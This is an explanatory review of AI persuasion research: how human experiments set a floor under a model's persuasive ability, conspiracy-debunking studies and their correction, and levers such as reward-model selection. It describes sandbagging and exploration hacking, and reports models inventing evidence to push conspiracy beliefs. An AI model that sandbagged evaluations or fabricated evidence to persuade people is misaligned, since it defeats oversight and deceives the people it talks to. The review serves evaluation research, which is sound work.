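# Human-subject persuasion experiments as a reference for what AI persuasion evaluations miss

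## What is an upper reference, and how is persuasion measured in people?

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe, prefer or do. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can try to persuade people with a written message or in a conversation, and researchers run randomized experiments to measure how far people's opinions move as a result. Before a new model's public release, AI developers and government institutes also want to know how persuasive it could be if used by a fraudster or a propagandist, or when arguing with the people whose job is to check its work.

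An AI evaluation measures only the abilities that the test brings out, so we can't tell from a low score alone whether the model or the test was weak. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from computer security. In one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a common type of programming flaw. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

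Experiments with people can expose part of the same gap for persuasion. Suppose a model moved people's opinions by ten points on a 100-point scale, but a test without human subjects estimated its effect at four points. The test missed at least six points. An experimental result used this way is an upper reference. It is a level of persuasiveness that people's answers have already confirmed, so a sound test of the same model should reach it.

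### Persuasion, tests of it and ways to fail them

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define persuasion as influence on a belief or action that a person can, at least in theory, resist. Their definition covers both rational persuasion, which gives people facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which deceives people or bypasses their reasoning. For example, a fitness coach might persuade a client rationally by explaining the health benefits of exercise, or manipulate them by shaming them about their body. The coach may do both in one session, and El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice. Some writers, such as Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, define persuasion more narrowly as giving people reasons they can inspect and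 reject, which excludes manipulation.

The broad sense of persuasion suits experiments better, because an opinion scale measures how much someone's opinion changed but not how the change came about. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) counted a model's manipulative cues separately from the changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. The frequency of these cues did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed.

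An internal evaluation scores a model's persuasive output without measuring attitude change in anyone. The scores may come from other models that play the persuadee (the person whose attitude the persuader tries to change), from a model acting as judge, or from human raters. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, for instance, Kowal, Timm and Godbout (2025) had one model try to persuade another on topics including conspiracy theories and incitement, while an automated evaluator looked for persuasive attempts. Their test measures willingness to persuade, so a model that constantly tried would score high even if it convinced nobody.

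Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists as methods careful prompts, access to tools such as the internet, and generating several answers and keeping the best. For persuasion, this might mean telling the model to argue from evidence, letting it search for that evidence, and sending only the strongest of a dozen drafts. The elicitation shortfall is the difference between how well the model can perform and how well it performed in an evaluation.

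Most shortfalls probably come from the evaluator's lack of effort or skill, but a model could also cause one by sandbagging, which means strategically underperforming on an evaluation. For example, a model capable of strong arguments might write weak ones because the prompt looks like a safety test. A related behaviour, exploration hacking, occurs during reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) defines the behaviour as strategically altering which attempts the model makes in order to influence the result of training. Suppose an evaluator rewards a model for changing people's opinions, hoping to draw out its full ability. If the model gives the same weak argument every time, every attempt earns the same score and training has nothing better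 to reinforce. Exploration hacking can thus be a way of sandbagging when an evaluator uses training to draw out a model's ability.

### One experiment from start to finish

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) each report a set of experiments from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. The two sets follow almost the same design, which serves as a useful template.

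The researchers recruit adults through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies. Recruits give informed consent and must pass a short screening task. Each persuadee then sees a policy statement, such as one saying that the government should build more social housing, and answers three questions about it on scales from 0 to 100. The average of the three answers is the starting attitude, or pre-measure.

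Next, software randomly assigns the persuadee to a treatment group or a control group. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, including those nobody thought to ask about. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from what happened after the assignment.

In the treatment group, the persuadee has a written conversation with an AI instructed to argue for the statement. The conversation lasts two to ten turns, each consisting of one message from the persuadee and one reply. In the 2026 experiments on political attitudes, the median conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell persuadees whether their partner was a human or a machine.

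The control group in the 2026 experiments also chatted with an AI, but about a neutral, non-political topic. This active control accounts for two effects unrelated to persuasion: people's answers may drift a little when they are asked the same question twice, and 15 minutes with a chatbot may make them more agreeable. Both effects occur in both groups, so they cancel out when researchers compare the two. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave their control group information cards that favoured one side, so their reported effect is how much more a conversation moved people than one-sided reading did. An eight-point effect in their design is therefore a different finding from an eight-point effect measured against a neutral chat.

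After the conversation, everyone answers the same three questions again, and these answers are the post-measure. The persuasive effect is the average post-measure in the treatment group minus the average in the control group.

Dropouts can bias this comparison. If people who dislike the AI's arguments quit before the last questions, the remaining treatment group is more receptive to those arguments than the group that was randomly assigned. In the 2026 experiments, between 3.5% and 5.0% of matched persuadees left without giving a final answer, and in two of the four studies the rate differed between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore calculated Lee bounds to see how much uneven dropout could have shifted the result. This method trims the group with fewer dropouts, once from the top of its scores and once from the bottom. The AI was still more persuasive than the human persuaders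 in both versions.

### Points, standard deviations and intervals

The following data are invented. They describe an experiment with 200 persuadees, half of them in each group.

| Group (invented data) | Persuadees | Mean before | Mean after | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with persuasive AI | 100 | 48 | 57 | 20 |
| Active control | 100 | 48 | 49 | 20 |

The treatment group rose by nine points. The control group rose by one without hearing any argument, so the persuasive effect is 57 − 49 = 8 percentage points (pp). A percentage point here is one point on the 0–100 scale, not 1% of people changing sides. An effect of 8 pp could mean that everyone moved by eight points, or that a fifth of the group moved by forty and the rest didn't move at all. Simon compares a shift of ten points to someone who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks to the barman,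 and leaves lukewarm about it.

Other studies use seven-point scales or different questions, so researchers often compare results using a standardized effect. The most common is Cohen's *d*, which Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, defines as the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. In the invented data, the means differ by 8 points and the standard deviation is 20, so *d* = 8 / 20 = 0.4. Textbooks label 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Lakens calls these values arbitrary. The value of *d* also depends on who took part. If participants' opinions had varied half as much, with a standard deviation of 10, the same eight-point difference would have given a *d* of 0.8.

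A different 200 people would have produced a somewhat different estimate. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, is 20 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 2.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 2.5 to 13.5 pp. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if researchers calculated such intervals repeatedly in valid studies, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. This rate does not guarantee that any single interval contains the true effect, and it holds only if the assumptions behind the calculation do.

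The pre-measure narrows the interval because much of the spread in final answers comes from where people started, and researchers can subtract that part. If starting and final attitudes in the invented data correlate at 0.8, the leftover spread falls from 20 to 12 points and the interval runs from 4.7 to 11.3 pp. With ten times as many persuadees, it would run from about 7 to 9 pp.

### From an effect in people to a minimum shortfall

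Let *C* be the largest persuasive effect that a model can produce in a stated setting, under whatever elicitation works best. Let *H* be the effect that an experiment found in people in that setting, and let *I* be the effect that an internal evaluation implies on the same scale. The elicitation shortfall is then *C* − *I*. Nobody can observe *C* directly. But a model that produced an effect of *H* was evidently able to produce it, so that, up to sampling error,

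*H* ≤ *C*, and therefore *C* − *I* ≥ *H* − *I*.

If the invented experiment gives *H* = 8 and an internal evaluation of the same model gives *I* = 3, the evaluation has missed at least five points. A cautious evaluator would replace *H* with the lower end of its confidence interval, 4.7, and claim only 4.7 − 3 = 1.7 points. If the statistical assumptions hold, that lower end exceeds the true effect in about one in forty experiments. When *I* has its own error, as it usually does, a cautious evaluator would also replace *I* with the upper end of its interval.

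If the internal evaluation instead implies 12 points, then *H* − *I* = −4, and the shortfall is at least −4 points. We can't tell from this whether the evaluation missed anything. The model's true ability might be 9 points, in which case the evaluation overrates it, or 30, in which case it misses 18. A difference of zero is equally uninformative. The comparison can therefore show that an internal evaluation scores too low, but never that it scores high enough.

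Two kinds of error could push *H* above *C* and break the argument. The first is selection. If a team tests fifty combinations of model and prompt and reports the highest result, that result will partly reflect luck. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of a maximally persuasive AI in their 2025 paper, they guarded against this by choosing the most promising conversations with a statistical model that was not fitted to those conversations' outcomes. The second is politeness, since persuadees who guess what the researchers hope for may report a change of mind they didn't have. An active control does little about this, because its members heard no argument that they could politely claim had persuaded them. The best evidence against this second error is that Hackenburg and colleagues, in 2026, still detected part of the AI's effect five to ten months later, when persuadees had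 much less reason to be polite.

### What has to match

The subtraction makes sense only if *H* and *I* concern the same model, task, population and scale.

A product name is not enough to identify a model. In the 2025 experiments, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved persuadees by 8.6 pp and the March 2025 version by 11.8 pp. The researchers attribute the difference to post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. If the experiment also gave the model extra training in persuasion and the internal evaluation did not, the resulting difference in results counts as a shortfall only if the evaluator's definition of *C* includes what such training could bring out. An evaluator worried about stolen or freely downloadable models would include it, but the case for doing so is weaker for a chatbot that stays under its developer's control.

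Tasks differ in format, topic and length. GPT-4o was about 2.9 pp more persuasive in conversation than through a single 200-word message. An internal evaluation that scores single messages will therefore measure less persuasion than an experiment on conversations, even with flawless elicitation. Populations also differ. Akbulut and colleagues ran studies in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, found significant differences between the three countries, and warn against generalizing results from one region to another.

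The scale is the hardest of the four to match. A model judge's score of seven out of ten is not an estimate in percentage points. Simulated persuadees' answers may not be comparable to people's either, even though they report attitudes from 0 to 100. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared how models and people respond to persuasive arguments and found agreement between 0.08 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that ordinary simulated persuadees scored 64 for human likeness against a human reference of 80, while a purpose-built simulator reached 81. An evaluator therefore has to calibrate before computing *H* − *I*, because the two quantities are otherwise not comparable. This means running the internal evaluation on conversations whose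 effect on people is already known and working out which score corresponds to which effect.

### A floor under ability

The upper reference *H* is a lower bound on *C*. It is called "upper" relative to an internal evaluation that may have scored too low. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a success in testing proves that a capability exists, while a failure proves little, because there is no principled way to tell whether the elicitation was as good as possible. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) argues formally that tests of behaviour cannot establish an upper bound unless the model cooperates.

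Experiments with people can also underestimate how persuasive a model can be. In the 2025 study, models told only to be as persuasive as possible had an average effect of 8.3 pp, and an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence raised it to 10.6 pp. If the researchers had tested only the first instruction, their *H* would have been valid but more than two points too low to serve as a ceiling, and even 10.6 pp may not be the maximum. *H* would also be lower if a model sandbagged by holding back with human persuadees. The inequality would still hold, but the guaranteed shortfall would be smaller.

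*H* is a floor only for the setting that produced it. The people being persuaded in these studies had agreed to take part, were paid for their time and gave their opinions minutes after the conversation ended. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to get fifteen minutes of sustained attention to a political argument outside a paid survey, and Simon thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. A model can have an *H* of 10 points and no effect on a voter who never opens the chat. Ordinary life also includes things that a single short session leaves out, such as months of daily conversation with the same assistant, so the effect there could be smaller or larger than *H*.

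## How much can conversations with an AI change belief in conspiracy theories?

Many psychologists thought evidence would do little to change belief in conspiracy theories. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, give two reasons for this view. The theories meet psychological needs, so believers want to keep them, and believers can treat any evidence against a theory as part of the plot. If a chatbot can shift such beliefs in a few minutes, an evaluation that gives the same model a low score for persuasion has probably missed something.

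### The 2024 experiment

The best-known evidence comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024). Each participant described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had led them to it. An AI condensed the description into a short statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The treatment group then discussed the theory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds, while the control group talked with an AI about something unrelated. Afterwards, all participants rated their statement again.

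The researchers also built a public website where anyone could try the procedure. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) reproduces the instructions used there. The model was asked to "very effectively persuade" the user to stop believing the theory, and was given the user's confidence rating. The user's reasons were sent as the first message, so the model could start by answering the evidence that user found convincing. Most of the model's messages were over 400 words long, and most of the users' replies were under 50.

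Unlike in the political experiments, participants here choose the belief that the AI tries to change, and the scale measures confidence in a factual claim rather than agreement with a policy. A ten-point change on one scale is therefore not equivalent to a ten-point change on the other.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand report that the conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20%. The reduction held across many kinds of theory and among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. In the first of their two studies, they contacted participants again after ten days and after two months, and the effect remained at two months. As in the political experiments, this persistence counts against politeness as the main explanation.

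The conversations also weakened belief in theories that nobody had discussed. The researchers measured this with a standard list of 15 popular conspiracy theories, including ones about a faked moon landing and the death of Princess Diana. Participants' stated intentions about conspiracy-related behaviour also shifted.

That spillover helps address a measurement problem described in the later paper *Just the Facts* (2026). The statement that persuadees rated often included the evidence they had cited, so a lower rating might mean only that they had given up one bad argument while still believing in the conspiracy. Dropping one argument would give them no obvious reason to doubt a different theory. *Just the Facts* also raises the possibility that people rate a belief unusually high just after explaining why they hold it, then return to their usual rating. The control group guards against this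 because its members also explained their beliefs.

The model seems to have relied mostly on true statements. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reviews fact-checks of debunking conversations like these and describes little evidence of falsehoods or invented facts.

### The correction

In June 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the 2024 paper to warn readers that it was looking into a problem. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the publisher's summary, describes two faults. The participant screening criteria in the manuscript did not match those in the analysis code, and an error in merging files had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. Outsiders had trouble reproducing the paper's exact values.

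The screening fault matters because screening determines who counts as a conspiracy believer, so a change in the criteria changes whose beliefs go into the average.

The three researchers posted corrected data in September 2026. After screening, the first study has 748 people and the second has 1,346, for a total of 2,094. The main analyses use the 2,044 who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The paper originally reported 2,190 believers.

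The corrected abstract keeps all the main claims, including the 20% figure, the two-month persistence and the spillover. The researchers recalculated the estimates on the new samples, replaced the figures and supplementary materials, and corrected the theories' topic labels. Their analysis of protest intentions now uses only the second wave of the second study. A ledger deposited with the code lists the corrections. Before *Science* finished its own evaluation, the researchers told the journal that the new results matched the old ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Effect sizes quoted to a decimal place from the 2024 article come from the uncorrected sample, so anyone using the study as an upper reference should take the number from the corrected analysis.

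The finding would very likely survive if the 2024 data were thrown out. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, 2026) that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. For *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), another independent team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, recruited people in the United States and Britain with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argue against a COVID-19 conspiracy theory that each person believed. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points more than in a control group that chatted about the fire department. In the treatment group, 12% moved from belief to scepticism, compared with fewer than 1% of the controls.

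Members of the original team have had similar results in other studies. Within days of the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested conversations about conspiracy theories surrounding it, too soon for a model to have learned about the event in training. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports a standardized effect of 0.38 among 789 adults. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations that addressed their specific claims lowered their confidence more than either an unrelated chat or a bare statement that the claim was wrong. Confidence fell most among the strongest deniers, though theirs also had the most room to fall.

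### What the 20% is a percentage of

The 20% reduction is relative, so a person whose belief starts at 80 ends at 64, a fall of 16 points. The Decoder's *Tailored AI counter-evidence can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, study finds* reported a drop of "about 20 percentage points", which would take the same person to 60.

The study included only people who rated their belief in their theory at 50 or higher out of 100. Their average starting belief was therefore between 50 and 100, so a drop of one-fifth would be 10 to 20 points. Control participants in these experiments barely change their ratings, so the persuasive effect should be in about the same range.

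Percentage changes can also mislead when comparing experiments with different starting levels of belief. Boissin and colleagues found that two rounds of conversation lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 10 points, or 11.8% of the starting level. In one of the 2026 experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, belief fell by 12.1 points, or 22%. The second drop is nearly twice as large as the first in percentage terms but only a fifth larger in points, because participants started at about 85 in the first experiment and 55 in the second. An evaluator computing *H* − *I*, the gap between an experimental effect and the one an internal evaluation implies, should work in points.

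Some people don't change their minds. Among the website visitors whose data Dollman analysed, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% gave the same number before and after, and 17% became more certain. These shares don't describe the public, because the visitors had chosen to come and were mostly well-educated Democrats. There was also no control group. The most common pair of answers was 100 before and 100 after, which some visitors may have given as a joke.

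### Is it the facts or the machine?

Costello, Pennycook and Rand next tried to find out which part of the conversation reduced belief in conspiracy theories. For *Just the facts* (2025), they randomly assigned 1,297 people to eight versions of the debunking conversation with GPT-4. In one version, they told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. In others, they asked people to debate the AI, instructed the model to inform people without otherwise trying to persuade them, or had it keep its answers short. Belief fell in all of these versions.

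Belief in the conspiracy theories did not fall when the model had to persuade without presenting any counterevidence. In an analysis of the model's strategies, only reasoning helped to explain the change in belief, and people who felt persuaded mostly credited the evidence. With about 160 people in each version, the experiment could have missed modest differences between the versions that worked. The contrast with the version without counterevidence is more informative, because a single restriction in the prompt took the model from a substantial effect to no detectable effect. In an evaluation, that would be a large elicitation shortfall.

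Boissin and colleagues tested whether people concede more to an AI than to a person, since an AI has no obvious party or neighbourhood and admitting an error to it may be less embarrassing. Of their 955 participants, 506 discussed a conspiracy theory and 449 discussed some other belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Everyone talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was an expert. They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-sounding style. Neither change made a significant difference to how much people's beliefs shifted. The deception worked only in part. Among those told they were talking to an expert, 45% later wrote about their partner as a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Accounting for these suspicions did not change the result.

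Ballot and colleagues, by contrast, found a larger effect when people were told that their partner was human. They told one group that it was talking with an AI and another that it was talking with a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make the human label believable, they added delays, spelling mistakes and "office hours" for the study. Relative to the control group, confidence fell by 13.8 points under the human label and by 7.9 under the AI label. Part of the gap may exist because they removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Those who remained could have been more trusting in general, and the AI-label group was not filtered in a similar way. To explain the difference from the earlier study, Ballot and colleagues suggest that health is a more personal subject than most conspiracy theories, and that people may have grown warier of chatbots since then.

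Either result would mean that the effect does not depend on people knowing they are talking to a machine. If Ballot and colleagues are right, experiments that tell participants they are talking to an AI understate how persuasive the same model could be when posing as a person.

Neither team tested an actual human persuader, and neither did the 2024 study. That study's comparison was an unrelated conversation, so it shows that entrenched beliefs can change, but not whether a well-prepared person could change them as much. Boissin and colleagues suspect that a human expert who could assemble the same facts and present them as calmly would do equally well, and that few people could, but they didn't test this.

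### When the model argues for the conspiracy

If facts explain the effect, a persuader arguing for the truth might have an advantage, since a false theory has less real evidence behind it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated it between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. They fact-checked the theories from the first three experiments and found that 91% were false.

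The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research organization FAR.AI had retrained to stop refusing requests. The second used the ordinary GPT-4o. The third repeated the second, except that the instructions required accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, each person talked to one of four newer models with its usual safeguards in place. In every experiment except the third, the instructions expressly allowed the models to invent evidence.

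In one extreme case, a participant began 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. The ordinary GPT-4o agreed and supplied fabricated evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. In a second conversation, GPT-4o rebutted the false claims, and confidence fell to 10%.

The averages were less dramatic but still large. In the table below, an "attempt" means the model argued for the theory when told to.

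| Model | Change when arguing for (points) | Change when arguing against (points) | Attempts to promote | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, refusals removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 97% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | +11.9 | −12.9 | 97% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 85% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88% | 88.6% |
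| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 94% | 82.1% |

These figures are changes from before to after, because Costello, Pelrine and colleagues left out a control group. They assumed that ratings would otherwise have stayed about the same, since people in earlier experiments who chatted about an unrelated topic hardly changed theirs. Even without that assumption, the first experiment shows that the model had an effect. Its two randomly assigned groups ended up 25.7 points further apart than they began. Any drift common to both groups cancels out of this figure, so the model must have moved at least one group by at least half of it, about 13 points.

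On average, then, GPT-4o was not detectably more persuasive when arguing against a conspiracy theory than when arguing for it, unless the researchers asked it to be truthful. In the first experiment, participants judged the two versions about equally unbiased and rated the arguments for the conspiracy as somewhat stronger. However, arguments against the theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments in favour, so truth may have helped most with the largest changes in belief.

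The newer models changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o did, but the experiments don't show how much of that is due to better models. The conversations were also longer, with a median of 9.6 minutes compared with about five and a half, and the models wrote roughly twice as many words as the ordinary GPT-4o. The participants were about a decade younger on average than those in the first two experiments.

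The instruction to be accurate cut the promotional effect by almost two-thirds, from 11.9 points to 4.6, and left the debunking effect roughly unchanged. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, the model did argue for the theory, but raised belief only 64% as much as the ordinary model did. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the first group. Judging by their numbers, the split seems more even. If the model had argued for the theory every time at that weaker level, belief would have risen by between seven and eight points, which accounts for more than half of the reduction.

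It is concerning in itself that mostly accurate statements can raise belief by several points. The model could pick out suggestive facts, leave out the context and let the persuadee draw the wrong conclusion, a practice known as paltering. A fact-checker checking such a conversation claim by claim may find little to flag. The finding also qualifies the earlier explanation that facts persuade people. People seem to be persuaded by statements that look like facts, since they can't check a dozen claims during a chat. In experiments on political persuasion, effects were also larger where claim density was higher, which suggests the same thing.

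Everyone who had heard the AI argue for a conspiracy received a correction before leaving. They read that the AI might have used false information, and then a new copy of GPT-4o with access to the transcript rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. With the ordinary GPT-4o, it finished 3.2 points below its starting level.

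This suggests that the damage is easy to undo, but the corrections came within minutes and from the same chatbot that had just admitted to misleading people. A person misled outside an experiment may never hear from the chatbot again. The researchers were obliged to correct their participants, so nobody knows whether the induced beliefs would have lasted two months, as the reductions in the 2024 study did.

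### Refusal and ability

GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models, does not fit the pattern in the table. Told to argue for a conspiracy theory, it tried in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and declined in 15.6%. Belief among the people assigned to hear the case for a conspiracy fell by 14 points. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues write in their abstract that the model "almost entirely refused". That is a little strong, since it complied about one time in five, but it clearly behaved differently from the other three.

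When asked to promote conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 lowered belief in them by 14 points on average, while Grok 4 raised it by 20.9 points. GPT-5.2's result mostly reflects how far it complied with the request, so an evaluation that reported only the average effect would be misleading if read as a measure of ability. It would make GPT-5.2 look far less capable of persuasion than Grok 4, even though GPT-5.2's 14-point effect was larger than the ordinary GPT-4o's in either direction.

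The inequality from the previous section, that a measured effect is a lower bound on ability, still holds here but is useless. An effect of −14 points shows only that GPT-5.2 could achieve at least −14 when arguing for a conspiracy, which is compatible with an ability of zero, 10 or 40 points. Its success in debunking doesn't show how well it could argue for a conspiracy either, because using true facts to talk someone out of a false theory is a different task from inventing a convincing case for it.

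Looking only at the conversations in which GPT-5.2 complied would be better than using the overall average, but the model's refusals would then determine which conversations are included. It may have complied mostly when the theory had more real evidence behind it, or when the persuadee was already leaning towards belief. If so, the result would describe its ability on the easy cases.

Separating a model's willingness to persuade from its ability requires measuring both how often it tries and how people's beliefs change when it does. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues measured both, using the automated evaluator from *It's the Thought that Counts* to count the attempts. In their first two experiments, removing GPT-4o's refusals made no significant difference to its effect on belief, because the ordinary version already complied 97% of the time. The same comparison for GPT-5.2 would require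 a version trained not to refuse and people willing to talk with it.

The right measurement depends on the threat. If a member of the public asks the ordinary GPT-5.2 for propaganda, its refusals are a safeguard, at least until someone finds a prompt that gets around them. They offer much less protection against anyone who can retrain the model, as FAR.AI did with GPT-4o. To learn what such a person would gain, a developer has to measure how persuasive the model is with its refusals removed.

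## Which changes to a model or its instructions make it more persuasive?

Removing refusals made little difference to GPT-4o, which already argued for conspiracy theories when asked. Other changes matter more. Developers can make a model bigger or change its post-training, and users can rewrite its instructions, tell it about the person it is trying to persuade, or have it draft several replies and send the best one. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each change affected political opinions in the United Kingdom. Its estimates for the individual changes are the same in the preprint and in the version *Science* published five months later, in December 2025.

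The three studies ran from December 2024 to May 2025. The researchers counted 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different people. The first study compared 13 models of very different sizes, the second concentrated on training methods, and the third tested four commercial models. Together they used 19 models and 707 policy statements. Software randomly chose each persuadee's statement, model and style of argument, and whether the model received personal information. The researchers could therefore compare two styles of argument, for example, without going through the control group.

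| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute | +1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | 2.91 to 4.09 |
| Reward-model selection, open models | +2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Reward-model selection, commercial models | +0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, open models | +0.26 | −0.17 to 0.69 |
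| Information prompt instead of basic prompt | +2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Personalization | +0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Conversation instead of one message, GPT-4o | +2.94 | 1.45 to 4.43 |
| Conversation instead of one message, GPT-4.5 | +3.60 | 2.55 to 4.65 |

The baselines differ from row to row, so adding up the gains would not give the effect of combining the changes.

### Bigger models and newer post-training

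Compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a common measure of its scale. The smallest model in the first study moved opinions by 1.2 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta trained with about 5,000 times as much compute, moved them by 8.7 points.

The cleanest evidence on scale comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who gave ten open models identical post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a 1.83 percentage point gain in persuasion. Among models post-trained by their developers, the gain was 0.32 points, with an interval of −1.18 to 1.85. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are probably much larger than GPT-4o, yet the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than either.

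The trend is least certain for the models that used the most compute. Companies don't publish how much compute their models used, so the researchers relied on outside estimates, and their figure for GPT-4o is four times higher in one supplementary table than in the main text. The returns may also be shrinking. Llama 3.1 405B used almost six times as much compute as the 70-billion-parameter Llama and was 0.75 points more persuasive, about half of what the trend predicts. Even if the trend holds, a hundredfold increase in compute would add about 3.2 points.

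OpenAI's update to GPT-4o added slightly more than that in under eight months. The gap between the two versions is 3.50 points, or 3.15 without the conversations that used reward-model selection. The researchers treat the versions as equal in size and attribute the gap to post-training, but they couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, and nobody outside the company could repeat it. An evaluation of the August version's persuasiveness would have been badly out of date by March.

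### Reward-model selection

In the second study, the researchers deliberately trained for persuasion. Their more successful method, reward-model selection, leaves the persuading model unchanged and adds a second model that predicts which reply will be most persuasive. The method has four steps.

1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from the first study, for which they knew each persuadee's attitude before and after.
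2. They cut each conversation into partial ones: the first turn, the first two turns, and so on. A six-turn conversation therefore yields six training examples.
3. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from a partial conversation, how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. The copy also learned to predict the persuadee's next message, whether they gave the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation. These extra tasks served only to keep it from fitting quirks of the training data.
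4. In a new conversation, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies to every message from the persuadee (20 in the third study). The predictor scored them all, and the software sent the one with the highest score and discarded the rest.

If *h* is the conversation so far, *r*₁ to *r*ₖ are the candidates and *R* is the predictor's score, the persuadee receives

*r*\* = the *r*ᵢ with the largest *R*(*h*, *r*ᵢ).

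*R* estimates the effect at the end of the conversation, so the method can favour a reply that asks a useful question over one that makes an immediate point. The method also works on commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain.

The benefit of picking the highest-scoring candidate depends on how much the candidates differ. If their scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 12 is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.9 above it. Going from 12 to 20 candidates therefore adds little, whereas doubling the spread of the scores would double the expected advantage. The real gain is smaller than predicted to the extent that the predictor is wrong about what persuades people.

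On the two open models in the second study, selection added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3. The smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 5.9 to 9.0, level with or slightly above the August 2024 GPT-4o, which scored 8.5 in the same study. This rise is the 51% improvement from post-training reported in the abstract. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on commercial models. Their own system doesn't quite demonstrate this, because although the small Llama could run on a laptop, the predictor that chose its replies was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Someone who didn't want to rely on OpenAI would have to train a predictor on an open model, and we can't tell from the study how well that would work.

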